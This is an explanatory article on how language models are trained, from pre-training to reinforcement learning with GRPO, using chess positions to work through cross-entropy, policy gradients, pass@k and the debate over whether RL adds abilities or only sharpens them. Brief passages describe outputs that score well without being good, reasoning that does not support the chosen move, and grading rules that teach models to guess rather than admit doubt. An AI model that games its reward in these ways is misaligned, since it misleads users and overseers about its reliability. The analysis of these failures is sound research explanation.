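# Pre-training and reinforcement learning in language models: what each stage teaches, and why chess may need its own practice

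## How a language model is trained, and why chess is a useful test

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to each fragment that could come next. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next fragment in an enormous body of existing writing. Further training then gets it to follow instructions, answer questions and solve problems. Since 2024, much of this further training has been reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts, a check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training or teaches it new ones. Chess is useful for studying this question because written games are plentiful and a computer program can grade any move.

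### Tokens and probabilities

The fragments, called tokens, are common words, pieces of rarer words, digits and punctuation marks. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training starts. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a 2026 model with a list of 200,019 tokens. Hashimoto (2024) illustrates the prediction task with the words "the students opened their", which could be followed by "books", "laptops", "exams" or "minds", though some are more likely than others. The model outputs one number for each token on the list, and the numbers add up to 1.

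Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives a probability for a whole text, and Kasy (2026), in *Large Language Models and Transformers*, accordingly defines a language model as a joint probability distribution over sequences of tokens:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

where the vertical bar means "given". To write, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. A setting known as the temperature keeps the draw close to the likeliest tokens or lets it range more widely. Because the draw is random, the same question may get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability, whether the action is a token, a full answer or a chess move.

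### The stages of training in Olmo 3

Few companies publish full details of how they train a model, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage for two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

Pre-training used a mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages supplied 76% of it, academic PDFs 14% and code from GitHub 7%. Most of the rest was mathematical web pages and papers, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04%. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language cut 252.6 billion crawled web documents to under 39 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The smaller model trained on the full mixture, while the larger one stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens.

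Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully selected body of text. For Olmo 3, this was 100 billion tokens, made up of some of the best pre-training text, mathematics and code problems, question-and-answer pairs, instructions and written-out reasoning. The team included the instructions and reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. The stage had a large effect for its size, raising the 7B model's combined mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8 and the 32B model's from 48.4 to 69.7. A further stage on long documents (50 billion tokens for the small model, 100 billion for the large) increased the amount of text the model can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000. It also reversed part of the gain in mathematics.

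Ettinger and colleagues call the result Olmo 3 Base, though in stricter usage a base model has only been pre-trained. The distinction matters for reinforcement learning because a model that has already seen worked reasoning is a different starting point.

Everything after this is post-training. For the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, post-training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is also next-token prediction, but on about 2.3 million chosen example answers. Other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had written the reasoning in many of them. Preference training came next, on 200,000 prompts. Each prompt had a better answer from a large Qwen model and a worse one from a very small Qwen model, and the training pushed Olmo towards the better one. The contrast between the two seems to have mattered more than the good answers themselves, since further SFT on the large Qwen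 model's reasoning made Olmo worse.

Reinforcement learning came last, on about 105,000 prompts. The model wrote several complete answers, or rollouts, to each prompt, and a checker scored them. In mathematics the checker compared the final result with a reference answer. In programming it ran test cases, and for instructions with precise constraints it ran a small function for each constraint. Such scores are called verifiable rewards. About a fifth of the prompts were general chat, where another language model scored the answers. Training used a variant of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each answer with the others to the same prompt and makes the better ones more probable. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, a blog post from a member of the team, explains that for code, SFT needs problems paired with solutions, whereas reinforcement learning needs problems paired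 with test cases, and the model has to find the solution itself.

The 32B model's scores after each part of post-training were as follows.

| Test | SFT | Preference training | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
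| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (short factual questions) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

Reinforcement learning helped most on tasks where a program can check the answer, and did little to improve knowledge. The gain on IFBench should count for less, because some of the constraints in the training prompts came from that benchmark's training set.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun once compared intelligence to a cake, with prediction as the bulk of it, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. *How did large language models get that way*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the comparison outdated by 2025 or 2026, but it still roughly holds for Olmo 3. Training the 32B model up to Olmo 3 Base took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 graphics processors, and post-training took about nine. The longer reinforcement learning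 run then added 21 days on 224 processors, about 12% of the processor time used for pre-training.

### How reinforcement learning came in

Reinforcement learning was first used on language models to train them from human judgement. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots, trained a network to predict their choices, and used its predictions as the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, with a penalty for drifting too far from the pre-trained model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to produce summaries that beat those of much larger models trained only with supervised learning. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models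 to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to instructions in general, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from helping a user. People preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The turn to checkable reasoning became public in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to make better use of its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and published its method. By that December, the researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling reinforcement learning from verifiable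 rewards the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). In 2026 Microsoft AI ran it for thousands of steps, after 30 trillion tokens of pre-training and 3.55 trillion of mid-training. This produced separate specialists in scientific reasoning, in coding with tools, and in helpfulness and safety, which the company then combined in a single model.

### One attempt or many: pass@k

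*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) includes an unusually clean experiment in which reinforcement learning was applied directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no SFT in between. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to setting out the reasoning and answer in the required format. Over 10,400 steps, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly went back over its own steps. It also mixed English and Chinese, so for R1 itself the company started from a few thousand example conversations and alternated reinforcement learning with SFT.

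Those two percentages are averages over single attempts. They leave open what the base model could have done with more attempts, and the usual measure for that is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times running with probability (1 − p)^k, so for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

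In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) show three programming problems that their model, Codex, solves 90%, 17% and 0.5% of the time. With ten attempts, the chances of at least one success rise to almost 100%, 84% and 5%. With a hundred, the chance on the hardest problem rises to 39%. On their full set of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

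The formula applies to one problem at a time, so an average pass@1 isn't enough to predict how many problems a model will solve in several attempts. Finding that out requires repeated sampling. With an average pass@1 of 15.6%, sixteen attempts would solve 93% of the problems if every problem had p = 0.156, but only 15.6% if the model always solved that share of the problems and never solved the rest.

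Nobody knows p exactly, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. Suppose p is 0.5 and a tester draws two samples. True pass@2 is 0.75, but the tester will estimate p as 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the formula gives 0.625 on average. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. This is the share of groups of k samples that contain at least one success. The best sampling temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, so a comparison at large k depends partly on the temperature the testers chose.

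### Game records, engines and ratings

Most written chess comes as game records in PGN (Portable Game Notation), which lists the moves after a few lines giving the players, their ratings and the result. A game may begin

`1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5`

meaning that White moves a pawn to the square e4, Black a pawn to e5, White a knight to f3, Black a knight to c6, and White a bishop to b5. The record never shows the board. To know where the pieces stand after move 30, a reader has to follow all sixty individual moves. FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation) describes a position directly. The starting position is

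`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`

Slashes separate the rows of the board, starting from Black's side. Capital letters are White's pieces, lowercase letters are Black's, and digits give the number of empty squares. The remaining fields give the side to move, the castling rights, any square where an en passant capture is possible, and two move counters.

A chess position often has around thirty legal moves. A language model can also write illegal ones, such as moving a captured piece or exposing its own king to capture, so a careful test counts illegal moves separately from bad ones. The small number of legal moves also affects pass@k. If only one of thirty legal moves is right, random guessing has about a 97% chance of finding it at least once in a hundred tries. Success at large k is therefore much weaker evidence of skill in chess than in mathematics, where random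 guessing rarely finds the answer.

A chess engine can rank the legal moves in a position and estimate how much worse each one is than the best. Stockfish does this by searching through millions of continuations, while Leela Chess Zero relies more on a neural network that learned from games against itself. Both play far better than any human, so a trainer can use either one to reward each move without waiting for the end of the game. Puzzles are simpler to check. They usually have one winning continuation, so a program only has to compare the model's move with the stored solution.

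Playing strength over many games has its own scale, the Elo rating. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

or about 0.76 for a lead of 200 points and 0.91 for 400. (Christiano and colleagues built their reward from human comparisons on the same principle.) Only differences carry meaning, and only among people who play one another. FIDE, the international federation, rates players in its own events. Lichess, a free chess website, uses a related system called Glicko and keeps separate ratings for blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game, and for slow "classical" games. In the Lichess forum thread *Lichess Rating against Elo*, one user likens the gap between the two organisations' ratings to that between apples and oranges, and points out that even Lichess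 blitz and Lichess classical do not convert. Another user, posting under *Lichess rating against Elo*, once looked up leading Lichess players and found their blitz ratings about equal to their FIDE blitz ratings, but their classical ratings some 200 points higher than FIDE's. That is an informal check on very strong players and no basis for a conversion. It is enough to show that "1800" means little until one knows which pool it comes from.

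Chess is a useful test of what each training stage teaches because it is fairly easy to separate reading about the game from practising it. Lichess alone has published billions of games, but it is hard to guess how much of a given training mixture they make up. Olmo 3's filters, for example, discard web pages with too many symbols or too few letters, which may well include bare lists of moves. Most games reach new positions within a couple of dozen moves, after which remembering old games is of limited help.

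Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to a language model or only makes it give on the first try answers it could already give by the hundredth. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is consistent with both views. They also disagree about whether reading games is enough for a model to play chess well. If it is, a model that plays badly may already be capable of better moves, and a suitable prompt or a little further training should bring them out. Otherwise, the model will have to choose its own moves and learn from the results.

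## What each training signal can and cannot teach

Suppose many recorded games reach the same chess position, where capturing a pawn looks natural but loses, and a quiet rook move holds the draw. Players captured the pawn in 70% of these games and moved the rook in 30%. A model that learns to predict the games perfectly will choose the losing capture 70% of the time. A model rewarded for the rook move will keep shifting towards it, provided it sometimes tries that move. The formulas for the two kinds of training explain both results. For simplicity, we treat each move as a single token.

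### Predicting the recorded move

Pre-training adjusts the network's parameters, written together as θ, to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

The sum runs over every token in the text. A token that the model considered certain adds nothing to the loss, and one that it considered unlikely adds a lot. If p is the model's probability for the rook move and 1 − p its probability for the capture, the average loss in the chess position is

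−0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.3, where it is 0.61 with natural logarithms. A model that chose the rook move 99% of the time would play the position far better, but its loss would be 3.23.

The same holds for any text. If q(y) is the share of cases in which y comes next, then

−Σ q(y) log p(y) = −Σ q(y) log q(y) + Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)]

Training can't change the term −Σ q(y) log q(y), which depends only on the text. The rest of the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. A perfect predictor therefore reproduces people's mistakes as often as people made them.

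On average, the individual updates also push the rook move's probability toward 30%. The network gives each possible token a score z, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, p_i = e^{z_i} / Σ_j e^{z_j}. If p is the rook move's probability, the gradient on its score is 1 − p when the recorded move is the rook move and −p when it is the capture. The average gradient over the records is 0.3(1 − p) − 0.7p = 0.3 − p, so the average update raises the rook move's score when its probability is below 30% and lowers it when its probability is above 30%.

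Since game records usually include the players' ratings, a good predictor can give the rook move a higher probability for strong players. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network called Maia-3 to predict human moves from the position, the recent history and both ratings. On 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, its top prediction matched the human move 57.1% of the time. GPT-3.5, a general language model, matched it 53.7% of the time. Even a perfect predictor would fall well short of 100%, because people choose different moves in the same position. In the example, it would be right 70% of the time by always guessing the losing capture.

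Models trained this way do learn human errors. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the first Maia networks, found that they predicted blunders better than versions of the engine Leela did. But *Otter* (2026), which describes a more recent predictor, reports that its model predicts too few blunders. That may be partly because the comparison uses only the model's first choice. If 60% of players find a sound move and the other 40% make a variety of blunders, the model's first choice will always be the sound move, even if it gives every move the correct probability.

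Scattered errors like these also explain how a model can outplay the people it learned from. *Transcendence* (2024) trained chess models on games by players up to a given rating, and the models exceeded that rating only when sampled at low temperature. Low temperature favours the most likely move, which acts as a majority vote and cancels out the players' separate mistakes. But if most players make the same mistake, the model makes it even more often than they do. At a temperature of 0.5, a model with the 70/30 split would capture the pawn 84% of the time, and near zero it would always do so.

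### Rewarding the right move

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, which is each output's reward R(y) weighted by its probability under the policy π:

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) R(y)

If the rook move earns 1 and everything else earns 0, J is simply p, the probability of the rook move. With longer outputs, nobody can add up every possible answer, and the checker is usually a program that offers no gradient of its own. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets around both problems with a step from basic calculus. Since the derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π,

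∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

The last expression is an average over the model's own outputs. A trainer can estimate it by sampling answers, scoring them, multiplying each score by ∇log π(y), and averaging the results. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that ∇log π(y) is exactly the supervised update for answer y. With right-or-wrong rewards, REINFORCE is therefore supervised training on the model's own correct answers.

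In the chess position, the model samples the rook move with probability p, and each sample contributes a gradient of 1 − p to the move's score. The average update from the reward is therefore p(1 − p), or 0.21 at p = 0.3. The average update from the game records is zero at that point, so the reward continues to raise p after the records no longer change it. As p rises, the reward's average update approaches zero only when p approaches 1.

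Someone could instead label the rook move as correct and train the model on that label. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) works through this case for image classification. Cross-entropy on correct labels and a reward for correct answers are both optimized by putting all the probability on the right answer. But their gradients differ by a factor of p, the probability the model currently gives that answer. At p = 0.001, the labelled example gives the rook move a gradient of 0.999, while the expected-reward gradient is about 0.001.

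Most versions of REINFORCE also subtract a baseline b from the reward, which reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average. The average stays the same because the extra term, b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = b ∇Σ π(y), is zero, since the probabilities always add up to 1. At p = 0.3 without a baseline, the rook move's score gets an update of 0.7 when the model samples the rook move and 0 when it samples the capture. With a baseline of 0.3, the updates are 0.49 and 0.09. Both sets average 0.21, but the baseline cuts the variance by about two-thirds, and the model now also learns from failed attempts.

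### How GRPO turns scores into updates

The baseline should be close to the reward the model can expect on the prompt. An earlier method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate it, often one about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid that cost. GRPO's baseline is the average reward of the group of answers to the same prompt. Answer i, with reward r_i, gets the advantage

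A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If one rollout in a group of eight plays the rook move, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The success gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With three successes, each success gets 1.29 and each failure gets −0.77. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common one.

Trainers often take several update steps on one batch of rollouts, by which time the model has changed since it wrote them. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying the advantage by ρ, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when sampled. It then limits the change by clipping. For each token, the method maximises

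min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A]

where clip keeps ρ between the two bounds. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token in a successful answer gains nothing further once its probability has risen by 20%.

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows why clipping matters for rare choices. In one round, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise almost to 1, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. If a move's probability rose by 20% a round, it would need 32 rounds to climb from 0.1% to 30%, even if every round contained a success. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 28% and kept the lower one at 20%. Clipping didn't affect the original DeepSeekMath run this way, because that run made only one update per batch, when ρ still equals 1.

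GRPO can also include a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, which guards against loss of fluency and odd outputs that happen to score well. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) defines the objective as the expected value of r/c minus the KL divergence from the starting model, so a larger c makes the penalty stronger relative to the reward. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^{r/c}, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With c = 0.5, the rook move would rise to 76% if it started at 30%, but only to 0.7% if it started at 0.1%. DeepSeekMath used a modest penalty coefficient of 0.04. The DAPO team dropped the penalty, reasoning that a model learning long chains of thought has to move far from where it began.

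### When no rollout succeeds

All this assumes that some rollouts succeed. If the model gives the rook move a probability of 0.001, a group of eight contains at least one success only 0.8% of the time, and a group of 64 only 6.2%. When every rollout fails, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. The update doesn't make the capture less likely either, because no rollout in the group did better. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that the update depends on the spread of rewards within a group, regardless of how many answers were wrong. The model also learns nothing from a group in which every rollout succeeds, since those rewards are all equal too.

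The average update is also small in this region, but how small depends on the method. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods by the weight they put on a prompt with success rate p. The weight is 1 for plain expected reward, 1/√(p(1 − p)) for GRPO and 1/p for maximum likelihood, the objective behind cross-entropy. In the chess position, where p = 0.001, the average gradient on the rook move's score is about 0.001 with plain expected reward, 0.032 with GRPO and 0.999 with maximum likelihood.

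Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one weighting to another, since every weighted objective is highest when all answers are correct, but they allow that the weighting may affect how training gets there. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* found that it made a large difference when training an image classifier from low initial success rates. Cross-entropy on the labels improved the classifier steadily, while REINFORCE made no meaningful progress, even with many samples per image. The paper's method, MaxRL, divides the summed updates by the number of successes instead of the number of samples, and with enough samples it closely followed cross-entropy. Part of REINFORCE's problem was therefore that it gave so little weight to the successes it found.

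No weighting helps a group that contains no success. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) notes that in small groups, a hard prompt often appears to have a success rate of zero, so it drops out of training instead of getting extra weight. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves a related bound in which, under the paper's assumptions, the expected-reward gradient shrinks to zero as any single outcome, including error, becomes certain. The DAPO team discarded groups with identical results and kept sampling until the batch was full of mixed ones. When they added this step after their other changes, their score on the 2024 AIME rose from 42 to 50. The step makes better use of prompts the model sometimes solves, but doesn't help with those it never solves.

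Clay and colleagues measured the problem by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before reinforcement learning and 99.9% afterwards. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to 10%. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the models, never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before reinforcement learning, and never did afterwards. After SFT raised its rate to 43%, reinforcement learning took it to 100%. The starting probability mattered more than the size of the model, as the formulas predict. There are both theorems and experiments on whether the same limit applies to real reasoning tasks.

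A more detailed reward can avoid the problem. When Clay and colleagues scored answers by how closely they resembled the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem that it solved 4% of the time. A right-or-wrong reward raised its success rate to 10%, and partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92%. This is strong evidence that the all-or-nothing reward was the obstacle, but weaker evidence that the model learned a new general skill, since it was trained and tested on the same problem and the grader already had the important steps of the solution.

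In chess, an engine's ranking of the moves can serve as partial credit. If eight rollouts contain several different bad moves, the model learns to prefer the least bad. But if all eight make the same move, such as capturing a pawn, they get the same score, and the model learns nothing from them however accurate the engine is.

### How much one example can teach

The same limits appear when one counts information. *bits per sample*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares how much a model can learn from the correct answer with how much it can learn from a pass-or-fail result on its own answer. A correct label to which the model gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so the model can learn more from a label it gave a low probability. A pass-or-fail result carries at most −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average, which peaks at one bit when passing and failing are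 equally likely. The table also gives the chance that a GRPO group of eight answers contains both passes and failures, since a group without both teaches the model nothing.

| Probability of the right move | Bits from a correct label | Most bits from pass or fail, on average | Chance of a mixed group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.01 | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 1.74 | 0.88 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99% |
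| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 57% |

The essay uses the phrase "The sky is" as an example. In supervised training, a new model immediately learns that the next word is "blue". With only a reward, it would have to try one word after another from a list of around 100,000. The essay concludes that reinforcement learning works best when tasks stay moderately difficult for the model. This helps explain why self-play succeeds in games, where an equally strong opponent keeps the result uncertain.

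Pre-training also gets a signal from every token, while a reinforcement learning rollout of thousands of tokens may get only one score. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that a model could learn at most 320,000 bits from one of the company's mathematics runs, which had about 10,000 problems and 32 samples each. At the same rate of one bit per rollout, R1-Zero could learn at most 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million rollouts. Olmo 3's pre-training covered trillions of tokens.

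Thinking Machines tested the estimate with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. If reinforcement learning conveys little information, a few added parameters should be enough to hold it. In the mathematics run, training about 3 million added parameters worked as well as training the whole 8-billion-parameter model. In supervised training on larger datasets, small LoRAs lacked the capacity to keep up. The bit count is therefore a real limit on how much a run can teach, but a poor measure of how useful the lesson is.

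*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author labels speculative, tries to explain why reinforcement learning on a strong model can produce large gains in hundreds of steps, and sometimes visible ones in ten. It argues that the few bits reinforcement learning provides all concern success at the task, whereas most of what pre-training teaches is irrelevant to any particular task. This fits the chess example well. Telling a model which of thirty legal moves is right takes about five bits, or only one if the model has already narrowed the choice to two equally likely moves. A game record provides many more bits, but they concern what people played, along with their names, ratings and openings. The essay also says that a few bits about the task can't teach a language from scratch, and it describes mid-training as a way to make the model capable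 enough for reinforcement learning to start.

The essay is less convincing when it argues that SFT on a model's own successful answers does worse than policy-gradient training because predicting every token obscures the signal. Davis and Recht show that if the model writes fresh answers each time, SFT on the correct ones follows, on average, the gradient of log p, where p is the model's probability of answering correctly. That objective also depends only on success. If policy gradients do better in practice, the reason may be that policy-gradient training also uses failed answers.

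### Which tokens get the credit

Suppose the model writes 300 tokens of analysis before playing the rook move. The analysis correctly shows that the capture loses, but it also miscounts the pawns and checks one line twice. GRPO gives every token in the rollout the same advantage, so the miscount gets as much credit as the refutation of the capture. *FIPO* (2026) contrasts this with PPO, in which a second network provides a separate signal for each token.

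Reinforcement learning can give every token in an answer the same credit and still work, because useless tokens also turn up in failed answers. In a group with four successes and four failures, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If the model checks a line twice in two successes and two failures, the updates to that habit roughly cancel, while a step that appears only in successes becomes more likely each time. But the cancelling takes many samples, and it fails when a useless habit happens to accompany success. The model can then learn to write reasoning that does not support its moves.

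The problem grows with the length of the task. If the only reward is the result of the game, and a model loses after playing 39 good moves and one blunder, training may make all 40 moves less likely. Scoring each move with an engine avoids this, but doesn't show which part of the reasoning led to the move. DeepSeekMath tested a similar remedy within answers, using a second model to score every reasoning step. Each token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that followed.

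Answer length also affects how much each token counts in training. The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers, so a token in a 1,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token answer with the same advantage. DAPO found that, as a result, the model learned less from good long answers and was penalized too weakly for long, repetitive ones. Giving every token equal weight added only a point to the AIME score but made training more stable.

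### The grader decides what the model learns

The reward is the only information about the trainer's intentions that policy-gradient training uses. In the first DAPO runs, answers that reached the length limit got a penalty even if their reasoning was sound. Excluding those answers from the update raised the AIME score from 30 to 36.

Training with a reward unrelated to the answer can damage a model's abilities. Clay and colleagues gave a version of Olmo 3 random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 86% to about 32% within 400 steps. Its general knowledge barely changed. By the argument used for the baseline, such a reward gives a REINFORCE update that averages zero, but individual updates are not zero and can add up to a large change in the model over a long run.

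Even an accurate grader changes how a model expresses doubt. Suppose a model has good reason to give one move a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. If it plays them in those proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always plays the likelier one, it is right 60% of the time. A reward for correct moves therefore favours always playing the likelier move, whereas cross-entropy favours probabilities that match how often each move is right.

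Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by sampling many answers to each question and treating the share that agreed as the model's confidence. Base models that answered briefly were well calibrated, so when about 70% of their answers agreed, that answer was right about 70% of the time. They argue that a base model with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy could easily lower its loss by becoming less confident, so pre-training should remove such gaps. Models that had been through instruction training with reinforcement learning were not reliably calibrated. Base models using a chain of thought weren't either, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause of poor calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration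 before reinforcement learning.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Under that rule, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so a model rewarded in the same way will learn to guess.

The chess position shows how much depends on what the grader rewards. A grader that consults a strong engine will reward the rook move. A grader that rewards the move from the game record will reward the capture 70% of the time, and training will push the model towards always capturing, which is worse than capturing 70% of the time, as it would after pre-training. If the grader rewards the result of the game, what the model learns depends on its opponents. If they refute the capture only one time in ten and otherwise lose, the capture scores 0.9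 points on average and the drawing rook move 0.5, so practice against them would teach the model to take the pawn.

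## The view that reinforcement learning only brings out what pre-training taught

Policy-gradient training can only reinforce answers that the model generates itself, so many researchers conclude that it adds little to what the model already had. In their view, pre-training supplies the reasoning, and reinforcement learning makes the model use the best of it more reliably. This is known as sharpening, meaning that probability moves towards answers the model already favoured and no new ones appear.

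Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They reasoned that a model with new abilities should solve problems that its base model fails even after many attempts. They therefore compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, with k as high as 1,024. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

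### Why the curves cross

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never, so average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%. But the base model has only a 0.98^256, or 0.6%, chance of failing all 256 attempts at a given problem, so its pass@256 is 99.4%, while the trained model's can't exceed 50%. The base model's pass rate is higher from 35 attempts onward.

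A model can lose the ability to solve the second problem even if training never penalises a correct answer to it. At a 2% success rate, a group of eight rollouts has an 85% chance of containing no correct answers, so luck may decide which problem the model starts learning first. Updates from that problem change the whole network and may move it away from the approach needed to solve the other.

Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to the number of possible answers, which is far too large to search blindly. Reinforcement learning therefore relies on the base model to produce sensible answers, and answers very unlike those it already writes are mostly nonsense and get no reward. They contrast this with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from scratch by playing itself and did not have this limit. Chess moves are easier to search than written proofs because a position has only about thirty legal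 moves, but a model that reasons in words before moving must again search the larger space of possible text.

### The evidence from repeated sampling

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each with a version that another team trained with GRPO. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Models trained for programming and for geometry problems with pictures showed the same pattern, though these started from instruction-tuned models.

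The team also used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B itself on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 similar problems and on MATH-500, a set of 500 contest problems. The scores are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
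| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

These figures are better evidence that reinforcement learning made no new problems solvable than that it made many unsolvable. After 150 steps, pass@1 on the test problems had more than doubled, while pass@256 was within a point of where it started. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, which scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on the test problems at k = 256, against 69.1% for the base model. The clearer drop in pass@256 came later, when pass@1 rose another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems. By then the model, training on 128 problems a step, had seen each training problem about 29 times, so overfitting may explain some of the drop.

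In two comparisons of individual problems, the trained model also solved almost none that its starting model had not. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a range of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of them.

By contrast, when DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, the whole pass@k curve rose well above the base model's. This shows that pass@k at large k can detect a gain.

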